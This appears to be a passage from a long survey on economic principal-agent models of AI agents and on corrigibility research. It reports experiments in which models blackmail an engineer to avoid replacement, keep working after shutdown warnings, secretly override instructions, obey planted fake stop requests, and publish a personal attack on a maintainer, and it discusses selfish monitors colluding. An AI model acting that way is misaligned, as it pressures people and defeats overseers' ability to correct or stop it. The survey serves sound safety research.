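Salib and Goldstein limit their proposal for AI rights to AIs of "moderate power", those roughly as capable as people, within a wide margin. People can control weaker systems without granting them rights. An AI strong enough to overpower humanity reliably might need nothing from people and risk nothing by attacking them, so the proposal wouldn't restrain it. Salib and Goldstein think moderately powerful AIs will be the dominant kind for some time, and that comparative advantage could keep even some superintelligent systems in that group.

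### When the AI needs people less

Mohseni models what happens as an AI grows past that limit. People and the AI divide one unit of resources, such as land, energy and materials. The AI is fully productive only if people get enough to keep up their labor and infrastructure. Otherwise it produces a fraction θ of its full output. Mohseni calls θ the AI's independence, which is 0 if the AI produces nothing without people and 1 if it doesn't need them.

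Let w be the share of resources that keeps people working, and n the share that leaves them as well off as before AI. If the AI cares nothing for people, a deal can leave both sides better off than they would be without each other only if

θ < 1 − max(w, n)

Suppose w is 0.05 and n is 0.2. An AI with an independence of 0.7 could produce 70% of its full output alone, or 80% by working with people and giving them a fifth of the resources, so both sides can gain from a deal. With an independence of 0.9, it would give people at most a tenth, which is half of what they need. The AI's capability doesn't appear in the condition, because a more capable AI produces more with or without people.

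People have some further protection if they can make the AI lose more when a deal breaks down. If refusing a deal would reduce the output of the AI with an independence of 0.9 by another 15% of its full output, it would accept giving up as much as a quarter of the resources. People could then get their fifth, though the AI would be worse off than if they didn't exist. This protection shrinks as the AI grows, because damage equal to 15% of its output today would equal only 1.5% once it produced ten times as much.

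The exchange condition guarantees only that a good deal exists. Like the firm whose agent threatened to publish its designs, people can count only on their disagreement payoff, which may be lower than their no-contract payoff. Mohseni calculates a no-contract payoff of 0.632. If a breakdown would halve that, an AI with all the bargaining power could reduce people's payoff to about 0.316, even if it depended on them completely.

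Competition among AIs would raise the share they offer people, but never above 1 − θ, which is all that human cooperation is worth to them. If several groups of people can supply what an AI needs, it can play them off against each other until each gets only its disagreement payoff. A small group that controlled all the chips could stay rich while everyone else became poorer than before AI. The others' welfare would then depend on how that group treated them.

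### How much an independent AI would have to care

Once the AI is fully independent, and people can't impose costs on it, they do better than before only if it cares about them. Let a be the weight it gives to their welfare, with the remaining 1 − a going to its own goal, and let k be its capability, or how much its goal gains from all the resources. Giving people the share n costs the AI k × n of its own output and brings them their old payoff b. It is willing only if a × b is at least (1 − a) × k × n, so

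a ≥ (k × n) / (k × n + b)

The table uses a needed share of 0.2 and a no-contract payoff of 0.632.

| AI's capability (k) | Least weight it must give to people |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.24 |
| 10 | 0.76 |
| 100 | 0.97 |
| 1,000 | 0.997 |

These figures are minimums under any bargaining rule. If the AI has all the bargaining power, they rise to about 0.84 for a capability of 10 and 0.98 for a capability of 100, based on the formula and payoff function in Mohseni's paper.

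The rise toward 1 depends on what Mohseni calls the premise of *insatiable goals*, that the AI's use for extra resources keeps growing faster than people's as the AI becomes more capable. Almost any open-ended goal benefits from more resources, but Mohseni acknowledges that the claim that this benefit grows with capability is a separate assumption.

Whether the AI's goals are insatiable matters a great deal. Mohseni solved the model for thousands of combinations of parameter values. Where the AI was highly independent, had strong bargaining power and could do people serious harm, the median weight it had to give them was 0.984 with insatiable goals and 0.511 without. No combination required near-perfect concern for people when the goals were not insatiable. An AI with limited wants could therefore be safe with fairly ordinary concern, though it would still need some.

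### Why caring AIs might lose out

An AI that leaves resources to people keeps less for itself than one that doesn't. Mohseni supposes that versions of an AI spread in proportion to what they keep. Selfish versions then take over unless someone penalizes them enough. If monitors catch a selfish version with probability q and take away a fraction f of its resources, the caring versions survive when

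q × f > share that caring versions leave to people

This is Becker's condition for deterring crime, with selection replacing choice. Suppose caring versions leave 20% of their resources to people and monitors catch half of the selfish ones. If offenders who are caught lose 30% of their resources, the expected penalty is 15%, which is less than the 20% that caring versions give up, so selfish versions spread. If they lose half, the expected penalty rises to 25% and selfish versions die out.

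The balance is more fragile if the monitors are AIs from the same population, because selfish monitors don't report each other. With the penalty of one half, selfish versions still die out if they start below 20% of the population, but above that level they take over because there are too few honest monitors. Mohseni therefore recommends choosing monitors from outside the population they watch.

For now, developers and customers largely decide which models spread, and Mohseni counts a developer retiring a bad model as a penalty. That may be enough to limit selfishness they can see. But customers may well prefer a model that hides its selfishness and offers a better price, and the penalty shrinks if detection gets harder as AIs become more capable.

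### Mohseni's replies to objections

Some very unequal partnerships in nature have lasted. Mitochondria, which supply energy to our cells, descend from bacteria that once lived independently. People also keep many domesticated animals, though few people would count becoming a domesticated species as a success. Mohseni replies that the stronger partner in these cases either still needs the weaker one or controls its reproduction. When the need ends, the weaker partner may disappear. One single-celled organism lost its mitochondria after acquiring a substitute for the function it still needed them for. The number of horses and mules in the United States fell by more than half after tractors and cars replaced them.

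A more hopeful objection is that AI could make the world so rich that supporting people would take almost none of its wealth. Mohseni agrees that this lowers how much the AI has to care, and that the required level would stay below 1 if human productivity rose as fast as the AI's capability. But an AI that doesn't care at all has no reason to give up even a small amount.

Such an AI might leave people alone, and Mohseni accepts that they would then keep what they had before. The danger is that an AI with open-ended goals would want their land, energy and materials, which it could take without a war by outbidding them.

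Hanson has suggested that people could live on income from their property if they and the AIs accepted the same laws. Mohseni replies, as he does to Salib and Goldstein, that laws protect a weaker party only while the stronger one gains from obeying them or somebody can make it obey. If people can no longer make an AI obey, enforcement has to come from another AI, whose own goals then matter, or from a restraint built into the AI itself. A legal system can therefore preserve an arrangement that people set up while they were strong, but it can't replace a trustworthy enforcer.

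### Where the two sides disagree

In both Thompson's and Mohseni's models, an AI that cares nothing for people treats them well only to the extent that it gains from their work or fears what they could do to it. Thompson assumes that the AI's income falls when people stop producing, while Mohseni assumes that people's contribution shrinks as AIs learn to do all human work and robots take over the chip supply chain. Neither model shows which assumption will hold. Mohseni grants that new kinds of human work might keep appearing, in which case the AI might continue to depend on people.

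They also judge the same outcome differently. When the AI that needs people pushes their payoff from 0.632 down to 0.316, self-interest has succeeded by Thompson's standard, because the AI has left people enough to live and work. By Mohseni's standard, cooperation has failed, because people have lost half of what they had before AI. The loss is also unbounded, because it includes part of what people already owned.

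Thompson's result is therefore better evidence against extinction than against large losses. Even the protection against extinction weakens if people's work becomes worth less than it costs to support them. For this reason, Mohseni recommends tracking how much of the labor, chips and power that AIs use still depends on people, as well as how capable the AIs are.

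## Whether AI agents behave like the agents in the models

The AI in Thompson's and Mohseni's models has clear preferences and acts on them, as does the purchasing agent that weighs a kickback against a penalty. Today's AI agents run on language models, which are trained on human text and then trained further, and nobody writes a list of payoffs into them. Only experiments can show whether these agents rank outcomes consistently and whether a promised reward or penalty changes what they do.

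### Whether they have consistent preferences

If an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, it has no consistent ranking on which to base a contract, and a trader could drain its money by repeatedly charging it to swap one option for another it prefers. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, tested twelve models for such cycles, including GPT-4o and Claude 4.6 Sonnet. They gave each model hundreds of choices between two investments that differed in expected return and risk, and required a single-letter answer. On an index where 1 is perfect consistency, the models scored between 0.86 and 1. All were risk-averse, to different degrees.

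Irrelevant details still affected how strongly the models preferred one option. Adding a third, plainly inferior investment changed the odds that they would choose one of the original two over the other, and scores on this test ranged from 0.12 to 0.92. The models had no chance to reason before answering, so Buchanan and Foster compare their choices to fast, intuitive human judgments.

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, found less consistency. They had seven open-weight models compare every pair among 50 items in each of four sets: jokes, potential victims of a runaway car, US cities by population, and isotopes by half-life. If a model has a single ranking with some random noise, and it picks A over B 60% of the time and B over C 70%, it should pick A over C at least 70% of the time. The models broke this rule more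 than noise could explain in nearly every case. GPT-OSS 20B, for example, would sacrifice a male athlete before a male executive, and the executive before an old woman, but the old woman before the athlete.

Chawla and colleagues suggest that a model may switch among several internally consistent rankings, learned from training text by many authors. Their estimates run from one ranking to almost five. But one of the highest, 4.9, came from a small model comparing city populations, which is a question of fact, not values, so some of the apparent variety probably reflects gaps in its knowledge.

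Hadfield and Koh cite work by Mazeika and colleagues in which language models behaved as if they maximized expected utility, and work in which Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell dispute whether the models' preferences are stable. Hadfield and Koh think the evidence is too thin to settle the matter.

Penalties would be hard to set for an agent with several rankings. Suppose a kickback is worth 50 to the purchasing agent nine times out of ten and 500 the tenth time (in thousands of dollars, as before), and the firm catches half of all kickbacks. A penalty based on the average gain of 95 would be 190, but deterring the agent on the tenth occasion would take a penalty of 1,000.

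### Whether promised rewards change what they do

*Of Models and Tin Men* (Phelps and Ranson, 2023) was an early attempt to test language models in a principal-agent problem, using GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as shopping assistants in 960 trials. The prompt told the assistant to act in the customer's interests but also to represent a company whose values conflicted with the customer's wishes. In half the trials, the company was Shell Oil and the customer wanted an electric car. GPT-4 almost always bought the gasoline car instead. GPT-3.5 bought it 62% to 77% of the time when it expected the company to read its explanation, and at most 9% of the time when it didn't.

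GPT-3.5 seems to have behaved like an employee who works harder when the boss is watching. But the conflict of interest was written into the prompt, the models were neither paid nor penalized for their choices, and GPT-4, the more advanced model, behaved almost the same no matter who would see its reasons.

In *Incentive-Responsive Agents*, Su (November 2026) tested promised rewards more directly. Su gave AI agents 60 office tasks, such as finding a free 90-minute slot in several calendars, under each of four conditions, for a total of 240 runs. Half the runs used a neutral prompt, and in the other half Su told the agent that its bonus and continued employment depended on success. Su also varied the resources. In half the runs with each prompt, a small DeepSeek model did every task on a fixed thinking budget. In the rest, a larger Kimi model with a bigger budget did the more valuable tasks,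 and an agent that failed any task got feedback and a second try.

Mentioning a bonus in the prompt had no detectable effect. The small model completed 90% of the tasks without the mention and 87% with it. Extra resources raised success to 100% with either prompt, at 4.8 times the cost with the neutral prompt. All of that gain came from the 15 calendar tasks, where success rose from 60% to 100%.

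Extra resources can improve an agent's work even if the agent doesn't respond to incentives. Suppose a firm reassigns a job to a more skilled buyer, gives her more time, and lets her correct her mistakes. If the work improves, the firm still doesn't know whether pay motivates buyers. Su's own definition requires an incentive to depend on verified results, but this experiment assigned the larger model according to the value of the task. Only the second try depended on results, and an agent got it by failing.

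The finding about bonuses is also weak. Most tasks were so easy that a bonus couldn't have improved the results, so the comparison rests mainly on 15 tasks. Nobody was going to deliver the bonus, and an agent that cared about bonuses would have had little reason to believe in this one. A better test would give two groups of agents the same computing time but make that time depend on good work in only one group. Su also reports large gains from incentives in a simulation, but Su programmed the simulated agents to respond to incentives.

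Language models can work out what a set of payoffs implies, as the sellers in Yao and colleagues' trading games did, but playing well was their task in those games. An agent that can solve such a game doesn't necessarily want computing time for itself while it does a firm's purchasing. Hadfield and Koh note that most people dislike work, whereas designers might build AI agents that have no wish to shirk. If the purchasing agent has no other use for its computing time, the firm needn't pay it a rent for careful work.

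### Whether they keep their promises to each other

*Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) studied bargaining with a board game. Two copies of the same model cross a small board, and each uses up a chip of the matching color for every square it enters. On most boards, at least one of them needs chips that only the other has. Players score 20 points for reaching the goal and 5 for each chip left over, so a player gives up points by helping the other. They can promise to use their chips for each other's moves, but nothing forces them to keep the promise. Six models played 80 boards under each set of rules, five of the models only once per board.

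Without contracts, the models broke 32% of their promises on average. The rate ranged from 1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94% for a small Qwen model, although all the models had the same rules and rewards. These rates include promises that players couldn't keep because they had run out of chips, so not every broken promise was a betrayal.

Wyse and colleagues then let players agree in advance which squares each would pay for, and software carried out the agreement. The average joint score rose from 77% to 89% of the maximum. Contracts in ordinary language, which another model interpreted during play, sometimes made results worse. On boards where each player needed the other, both reached the goal 79% of the time with a software contract, 61% with no contract and 46% with an ordinary-language one. Players often treated an ordinary-language contract as a reason to refuse further trades they still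 needed.

Enforcement helped these agents, as economists would expect, but the stronger players made little use of their bargaining power. On boards where one player could finish alone, software contracts raised the weaker player's average score by 68% but did not significantly change the stronger player's. Wyse and colleagues think the stronger players may have failed to spot better deals. Newer models may bargain harder, judging by the very low offers that buyers made in Yao and colleagues' study.

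### Blackmail by agents facing replacement

The best-known evidence that an AI agent might threaten its principal comes from a 2025 Anthropic study. In the study, an AI model with access to a fictional company's emails learns that an engineer is about to replace it and is having an affair. Fortune (2025) reports that Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash both resorted to blackmail 96% of the time. The software developer Willison writes in *Agentic Misalignment* that Anthropic tested 16 models in total. The study's main weakness is that the scenario left the model only two real options, accepting replacement or attempting blackmail. The rates don't measure how often a working agent would be in that position.

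Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has avoided blackmail completely on the same test. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) repeated two of the published scenarios, with three runs per condition. Every model refused to leak company secrets in every run. In the blackmail scenario, the models either refused or ran out of space partway through what looked like a refusal. The paper concludes that a real test now needs harder, less widely known scenarios.

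Blackmail also seems to depend heavily on the scenario. *The Shadow Self* (2026) tested nine models in a wider range of situations and found blackmail rates between 0% and 1.1%. The rate for a Gemini 2.5 model was about 1%. Resistance to shutdown was much more common, at 13% to 21%.

An agent that rarely resorts to blackmail may still disobey instructions. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) placed twelve models in a fictional AI laboratory whose research agent had objected to an experiment, and ran each model through the scenario 20 times. Gemini 3.1 Pro overrode its instructions in 19 runs and hid this from the researchers in 11 of them. Kimi K2.6 was the only other model to override its instructions secretly, which it did once. Most of the other eleven models sometimes intervened openly without permission, in up to 13 of the 20 runs.

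These models objected to the experiment because of its effect on AI welfare, not because they wanted pay or their own survival, and a firm can't easily buy off such an objection. Lynch and colleagues warn against using the rates to rank models, because they searched for scenarios that would produce failures and adjusted this one using only some of the models.

They also describe an incident outside any test. A volunteer who maintains widely used software rejected an AI agent's contribution, and the agent published a personal attack on him to make him change his mind. One case shows that such pressure can happen, but nobody knows how many other agents accepted a similar rejection.

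### Carrying on after an order to stop

In economic models, an agent resists shutdown if it would lose future rewards. Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2026) tested for resistance by giving thirteen AI models a series of math problems and warning them partway through that they were about to be shut down. Thorstad (2026) reports in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that the three most capable models (o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4) kept answering questions after the warning in 88% to 95% of runs. When the prompt told them to comply with shutdown, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% when the prompt said that shutdown took priority over every other instruction.

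Thorstad doubts that this supports fears of catastrophe. The experiment used a single kind of task in which carrying on did no significant harm, and only one model still resisted often after an explicit instruction. This last result is less reassuring if a firm omits the instruction.

The largest test so far is *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, October 2026). It inserted requests to stop at various points in 150 recordings of programming work. Seven models responded to these requests, which were worded in six different ways, for a total of 63,000 trials. Each model could check a digital signature to find out whether a request came from its operator.

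With the check available, the models failed to comply in 0.8% of tests on one set of programming tasks, 3.6% on another and 1.4% on recordings of real developers at work. The table gives the results for the tasks with the highest average failure rate. For comparison, Biyani and colleagues ran the same requests without a signature check. They also planted 32 fake requests per model in files the agent read while working.

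| Model | Didn't stop, signature check available | Didn't stop, no signature check | Obeyed a fake request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

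Some apparent resistance is reasonable caution about who is giving the order. Fable 5 ignored nearly a quarter of the unsigned requests to stop, but it also ignored all but one of the fakes, and it always stopped on these tasks when it could check the signature. Gemini usually stopped no matter who asked, so a competitor could have halted its work with a line in a spreadsheet. But doubt about the sender doesn't explain every failure, because on the recordings of real developers, 61% of the failures came after the agent had confirmed that the request was genuine.

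The models in this test responded to a recorded conversation, and no real process was at stake. Biyani and colleagues point out that the test also can't detect an agent that persuades its operator never to ask, and that it covers only goals the agent received in its instructions. Goals an agent picked up in training might produce more resistance.

### Explaining the results

Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), of Google DeepMind, ran a follow-up to the math experiment. As Thorstad describes it, resistance disappeared in three leading models when the prompt explained that the operator was going to wipe them and replace them with a more capable system. If the models had a stable wish to keep running, they should have resisted most in this case, because the shutdown was permanent. Resistance also disappeared when the prompt explained exactly how to comply. These results suggest that the models had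 misunderstood which instruction took priority.

*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) offers some evidence on the other side. It asked models whether to replace an AI system with a better one, first in the role of the current system and then in the role of the replacement. Models often recommended whichever system they were playing, especially when the two differed in performance by less than 2%. But they may have favored that system because they took arguing for it to be part of the role, and the study tested only their advice, not their actions.

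A wish to finish the task fits the shutdown results better. In *ShutdownMod*, models were most compliant when the message said that the task had been cancelled, which left nothing to finish. That message also didn't mention termination, so complying required less of them. When models didn't comply, they said that the task came first in 12% to 26% of cases, depending on the data, and that they were nearly finished in another 5% to 14%. Kimi treated a warning that its budget was almost used up as a reason to hurry. The timing of failures fits less well, because they became more common toward the end of the work on one set of tasks and less common on another.

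Imitation is the most likely source of the blackmail. Anthropic now believes that the behavior came mainly from the model's original training on text, and that later training, mostly on ordinary chat, did too little to discourage it. In one experiment, training on documents describing Claude's principles and stories about admirable AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, though the material was unrelated to the test scenario. *How Large Language Models are Designed to Hallucinate* (2025) also provides evidence for imitation. Ten of its twelve models used more language about self-preservation when the prompt was longer, which the paper attributes to the many human pleas for survival in training text. However, the paper measured only what the models wrote. Training on stories could also change an agent's goals as well as its habits of imitation.

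Models may also be reacting to an obviously artificial situation. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) found that threatening a preview version of Claude Opus 4.5 with replacement generally made it more suspicious of the scenario. Suspicion could bias the results in either direction, since a model might play along with the scenario or behave better than it otherwise would. In Lynch and colleagues' laboratory scenario, Gemini secretly overrode its instructions in 7 of the 12 runs where it remarked that it might be in a test and in 4 of the other 8, a difference too small to mean much.

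The experiments suggest that models misbehave more because of unfinished tasks, unclear instructions and imitation than because of any lasting goal of their own. They can't rule out such a goal, because an agent that had one would behave well if it recognized the test. Training can also improve a model's test score without changing its behavior much elsewhere. Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone after training on similar scenarios, but in very different situations it misbehaved much more often than later Claude models.

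### Which economic results survive

The results about deterrence assume that the agent has stable goals. A fine works only if the agent weighs it against the gain, and an efficiency wage works only if the agent also cares about next month's pay. Myerson's postponed rewards also depend on the agent caring about the future, as does a trading partner's honesty. An agent that wants only to finish its current order gives next month no weight, so d is zero and it will cheat whenever cheating helps with the order. An agent that imitates people in similar situations might respond to a bonus by acting like a diligent employee or a corrupt one, depending on what the rest of the prompt resembles.

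Some reassuring results about threats fail too. In Shavell and Spier's model, a victim can safely refuse to pay if the threatener would lose by carrying out the threat. But an AI agent acting out a familiar plot might publish the firm's designs even if it would lose by doing so, or publish them after the firm has paid.

Other results don't depend on what the agent wants. In the expression V + S − R − D − X, X can include what the agent destroys by mistake as well as what it steals, and both are limited by what the agent can reach. The firm's disagreement payoff still depends on whether it has kept its records and a working substitute. An agent with no assets can't pay for an accident or a theft. Ownership of the hardware and credentials matters even more if the agent is unreliable, because the owner can cut off its access without its cooperation. If a firm instead relied on asking 1,000 copies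 to stop, and they failed to comply at the 3.6% average rate, about 36 would continue.

Erratic behavior also makes the most alarming predictions less likely. Christiano's influence-seeker has to perform well for years while it waits for its chance, which requires a steady goal. An erratic agent is more likely to misbehave early and visibly, and Carlier and Davidson's claim that people would notice and stop using it is most convincing in that case. However, identical copies may all make the same mistake in the same situation, so a firm could lose all its purchasing agents on one day even if none of them planned it.

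Agents may not stay erratic. Buchanan and Foster also trained an open-weight model to adopt a chosen attitude to risk, and its choices then closely matched the target. Firms have good reason to want such consistency in agents that work on long projects. The more consistent an agent's goals become, the better it will fit both the models of deterrence and the models of agents that wait for the right moment to seize control.

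## Agents that do not value control, and principals that can do without them

If training gives AI agents steadier goals, it matters more which goals they have. An employer has to take a worker's goals largely as given and design the contract around them, but a developer can also try to shape what an agent wants, so that the firm doesn't have to reward it for loyalty or compete with it for control of the off switch.

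The right to shut down an agent is a residual control right, because no contract can list every situation in which the firm should use it. Owning the switch gives the firm effective control only if the agent leaves the switch alone. AI researchers call an agent *corrigible* if it accepts correction and shutdown and doesn't try to influence whether they happen. In 2015, Nate Soares and colleagues took a first step toward designing such an agent. At best, their method made an agent indifferent between disabling its switch and switching itself off.

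### An agent that isn't sure what its principal wants

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies an agent that wants whatever a particular person wants but doesn't know exactly what that is. Suppose the purchasing agent is considering a large order that it thinks has a 60% chance of gaining the firm $100,000 and a 40% chance of losing it $80,000. The manager knows which would happen. The agent can place the order without asking her, propose it and wait for her decision, or drop it.

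Placing the order at once is worth 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 80 = 28 on average, and dropping it is worth nothing. If the agent waits, the manager approves the order only if it is good, so waiting is worth 60. The agent gains 32 by waiting, which is the average loss that her veto prevents. If the manager never makes a mistake, the general formula is

gain from waiting = the smaller of (chance of good × benefit) and (chance of bad × harm)

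An agent in this position would protect the switch, because the switch improves the results it cares about.

Waiting is worthwhile only because the manager's decision depends on whether the order is good. If shutdown happened at random, like a power cut, waiting would never beat the better of the other two options. Shutdown is random in this way in Saklakov's model, which is why the agent would give something up to escape it.

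The agent has less reason to wait if it is confident or if the manager makes mistakes. The manager in the last column of the table is equally likely to misjudge good and bad orders.

| Agent's confidence that the order is good | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting if the manager never errs | Highest error rate at which the agent waits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 28 | 60 | 35% |
| 90% | 82 | 90 | 8% |
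| 99% | 98.2 | 99 | 0.8% |
| 100% | 100 | 100 | 0% |

An agent that is 99% sure would override a manager who is wrong once in every hundred decisions. Sometimes people would want that. For example, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't give the child an off switch. In their version of the model, people seldom make mistakes when a lot is at stake, which makes waiting more attractive for important decisions.

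*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) reaches a similar result for an agent that learns what people want from their past choices. If those people choose imperfectly, the agent will leave its off-switch alone only if it keeps track of how unsure it is. A system that produces only a single best guess has no such uncertainty to make it defer. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) adds that the usual way of collecting preferences, asking people to pick the better of two answers, can make them look less reliable than they are. Someone who can't compare the two answers may choose differently the next time, and the agent will treat the change as a mistake.

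Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that an agent is most useful when its uncertainty matches the evidence it has, so designers can't solve the problem by making it as unsure as possible. More uncertainty makes the agent more willing to wait but less useful, and its usefulness falls faster when it has many actions to choose from. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes a fine balance between an agent that resists correction and one that is too inefficient to be worth having.

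The agent may also have other ways to find out what the manager wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that it might then disable its switch, gather the information, and decide for itself. *The Veto Variable* (2026) adds that the argument for deferring fails if the agent treats its goal as settled, because it learns nothing from a human override, which only hinders it.

The larger limitation is that this agent wants what the manager wants, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues openly state. In their model, conflict arises only because nobody can write a reward function that covers every case, which they compare to an incomplete contract. An agent that wants computing time for itself learns nothing from a veto about how to get more of it. The off-switch game therefore helps only with an agent that has the right aim but incomplete knowledge.

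### What the human doesn't know

Even an agent with the right aim may bypass people if it knows things they don't. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an assistant that deletes files by running a piece of code. The user knows whether her computer has version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant knows whether the code is legacy or modern. The four combinations are equally likely. The table gives the value of running the code, and not running it is worth zero.

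| User's system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits, the user can judge only by her own system's version. She refuses on version 1.0 and approves on version 2.0, for an average payoff of 1. The average rises to 1.75 if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and waits only when the code is modern. Under this plan, which is the best available, the assistant bypasses the user half the time, even though they want the same thing and she reasons perfectly.

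If the assistant could tell the user which code it had, she could decide every case correctly, the average would rise to 2, and the assistant could always wait. But smaller improvements in information or communication can make it wait less often. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the assistant always waits for a user who knows only the first digit of her version number. If she knows the whole number, it runs one type of code without asking. Garber and colleagues also construct games in which an assistant that always waits would hardly ever wait if it could send one more message.

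An agent that knows everything the human knows never needs to wait, and more capable agents are likely to come closer to knowing that much. In this model the assistant shares the user's aims, so she benefits when it bypasses her. A firm that isn't sure of its agent's aims might reasonably insist that the agent always wait, giving up the difference between a payoff of 1.75 and a payoff of 1 to keep its right to stop the agent.

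### Agents that are indifferent to when they stop

The philosopher Elliott Thornley has tried to remove an agent's reason for resisting shutdown without relying on the agent to share its principal's aims. In 2024 he proved that, under six assumptions about rational choice, an agent that expects to do better with its shutdown button unpressed will try to stop anyone from pressing it, and one that expects to do better with the button pressed will try to press it. An agent that distinguishes between outcomes well enough to be useful will often have one of these expectations.

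In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) proposes training agents to have preferences only between outcomes in which they run for the same length of time. Such an agent prefers a good week's work to a bad week's work but has no preference between running for a week and running for a month. Thornley proves that, under some further conditions, the agent will ignore how its actions change the odds of running for longer.

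Suppose the purchasing agent expects to save the firm 10 if someone shuts it down tonight and 100 if it runs for a month, and the two outcomes are equally likely. By spending 1 of those savings, it could cut the chance of shutdown tonight to 10%. An ordinary agent would do so, because the expected savings rise from 55 to 90. Thornley's agent instead compares 9 with 10 if it is shut down tonight, and 99 with 100 if it runs for a month. Spending the money lowers the savings in both cases, so the agent doesn't spend it.

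Thorstad objects that this indifference makes agents much less useful. Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained agents along these lines in small grid games. One game lasts two moves, but an agent can extend it by three and collect an extra coin. Agents with ordinary training often learn to extend the game, while Cullen's agents are meant to do so only about half the time. They would do the same even if the longer game offered a thousand extra coins, so there is no limit to how many coins they might give up.

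This objection matters most when an agent has to keep itself going, like a probe in deep space. The machine-parts firm would lose less, because it pays for its own servers and can decide how long the agent runs. It would still have to watch for other systems the agent sets up, because an agent that doesn't mind being switched off could build a helper that does. But the agent wouldn't give up anything to hide the helper just to run longer, which should make the helper easier to find.

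### Whether the problem is as hard as it looks

Thorstad also thinks that Thornley's theorem makes shutdown look harder than it is. Thorstad's dog would rather eat the things it picks up on walks, but it drops them when told to. Similarly, an AI agent might prefer to keep running until somebody asks it to stop, and then prefer to stop. A request to stop is also evidence that carrying on would do harm. The theorem doesn't include requests to the agent, so it leaves out these effects.

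Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar give a different reason to expect resistance. They assume that a trained agent is equally likely to have any goal that would have earned the highest reward in training, however that goal would make it behave in new situations, and they argue that most such goals favor staying on. Thorstad replies that this assumption is wrong because learners apply what they have learned to new cases. People who have never seen an unattended albino snake still know not to steal it, and language models generalize too.

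Thorstad therefore restates the problem more narrowly, as how to build agents that shut down on request when their actions would lead to an existential catastrophe, don't try to prevent such requests, and otherwise pursue their goals competently. Soares and colleagues also wanted agents to repair broken safety measures and not to deceive their programmers. Thorstad leaves those requirements aside and asks critics to show why even the narrow problem is hard.

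That demand is fair, and it is much like the one Hanson made of people who predict unusual agency costs. But the narrow version leaves out most of the losses a principal might care about. An agent could comply with it and still refuse to stop emptying the firm's accounts. People also have to decide whether to stop an agent before they know how much harm it would do. And a request to stop changes the agent's mind only if the agent cares about the harm, and a developer may not be able to check whether it does.

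### Putting obedience first

A designer could make obedience count for more than anything else, instead of making the agent indifferent to shutdown. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, gives the agent five separate objectives in order of priority: waiting for human approval, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing its task. The agent adds up its weighted scores on these objectives, and the weights are far enough apart that success at the task can't make up for disobedience.

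Suppose the weights are 10, 8, 6, 5 and 1, and the task can be worth anything from −1 to 1. The agent scores +10 for waiting and −10 for acting without approval, a difference of 20. Truthfulness, caution and the task together can change its score by at most 19, and interfering with the switch only loses it points. So the agent waits, however attractive the order looks. This works because Nayebi limits how much the task can be worth. The models of seizing control had no such limit on the prize.

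Nayebi proves that an agent with these objectives is corrigible in a single decision, even if the human is irrational or knows less than the agent. Benavoli and colleagues also recommend giving a shutdown instruction strict priority over every other task. In their version, the agent should want to stop only when told to, so it has no reason to press the shutdown button itself.

The guarantee is much weaker for an agent that makes many decisions. Nayebi's theorem for that case requires the margin protecting each safety objective to exceed anything the agent could gain later by breaking a rule now. By the formulas in the paper, the margin can be that large only if the agent gives the next step less than an eleventh of the weight it gives the present one. Few agents that can manage a long project would discount the future so heavily.

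The main objection is that someone has to turn words such as "truthful" and "irreversible" into scores that a computer can learn. Nayebi acknowledges this and considers it an ordinary machine learning problem. But Christiano's scenario began with poorly measured goals, and an agent that learned the wrong score for obedience would give that score the highest priority. Nayebi also proves that no general procedure can determine whether an agent that has been tampered with will ever misbehave, although checks over a limited number of steps are feasible.

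An obedient agent isn't necessarily a beneficial one either. It waits for approval, but an overloaded manager will approve most orders unread.

### Making shutdown the goal

Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, discusses giving an agent the main goal of being shut down. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) notes that such an agent is fairly safe but would shut itself down instead of working. Conitzer's answer is to put the off switch where only a dangerously capable agent could reach it. A weaker agent can't reach the switch, so it pursues its second goal of being helpful.

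The agent would run inside two software enclosures, one within the other. The outer enclosure is as strong as its designers can make it, while the inner one is deliberately weak and has the off switch just beyond it. If the designers worry that the agent might gain unrestricted access to the internet, they could set up a web page that shuts the agent down when it visits, and tell the agent about the page. An agent that got online would then use its access to switch itself off. People could also offer shutdown as a reward for good work, and would lose little by doing so if they had another agent ready.

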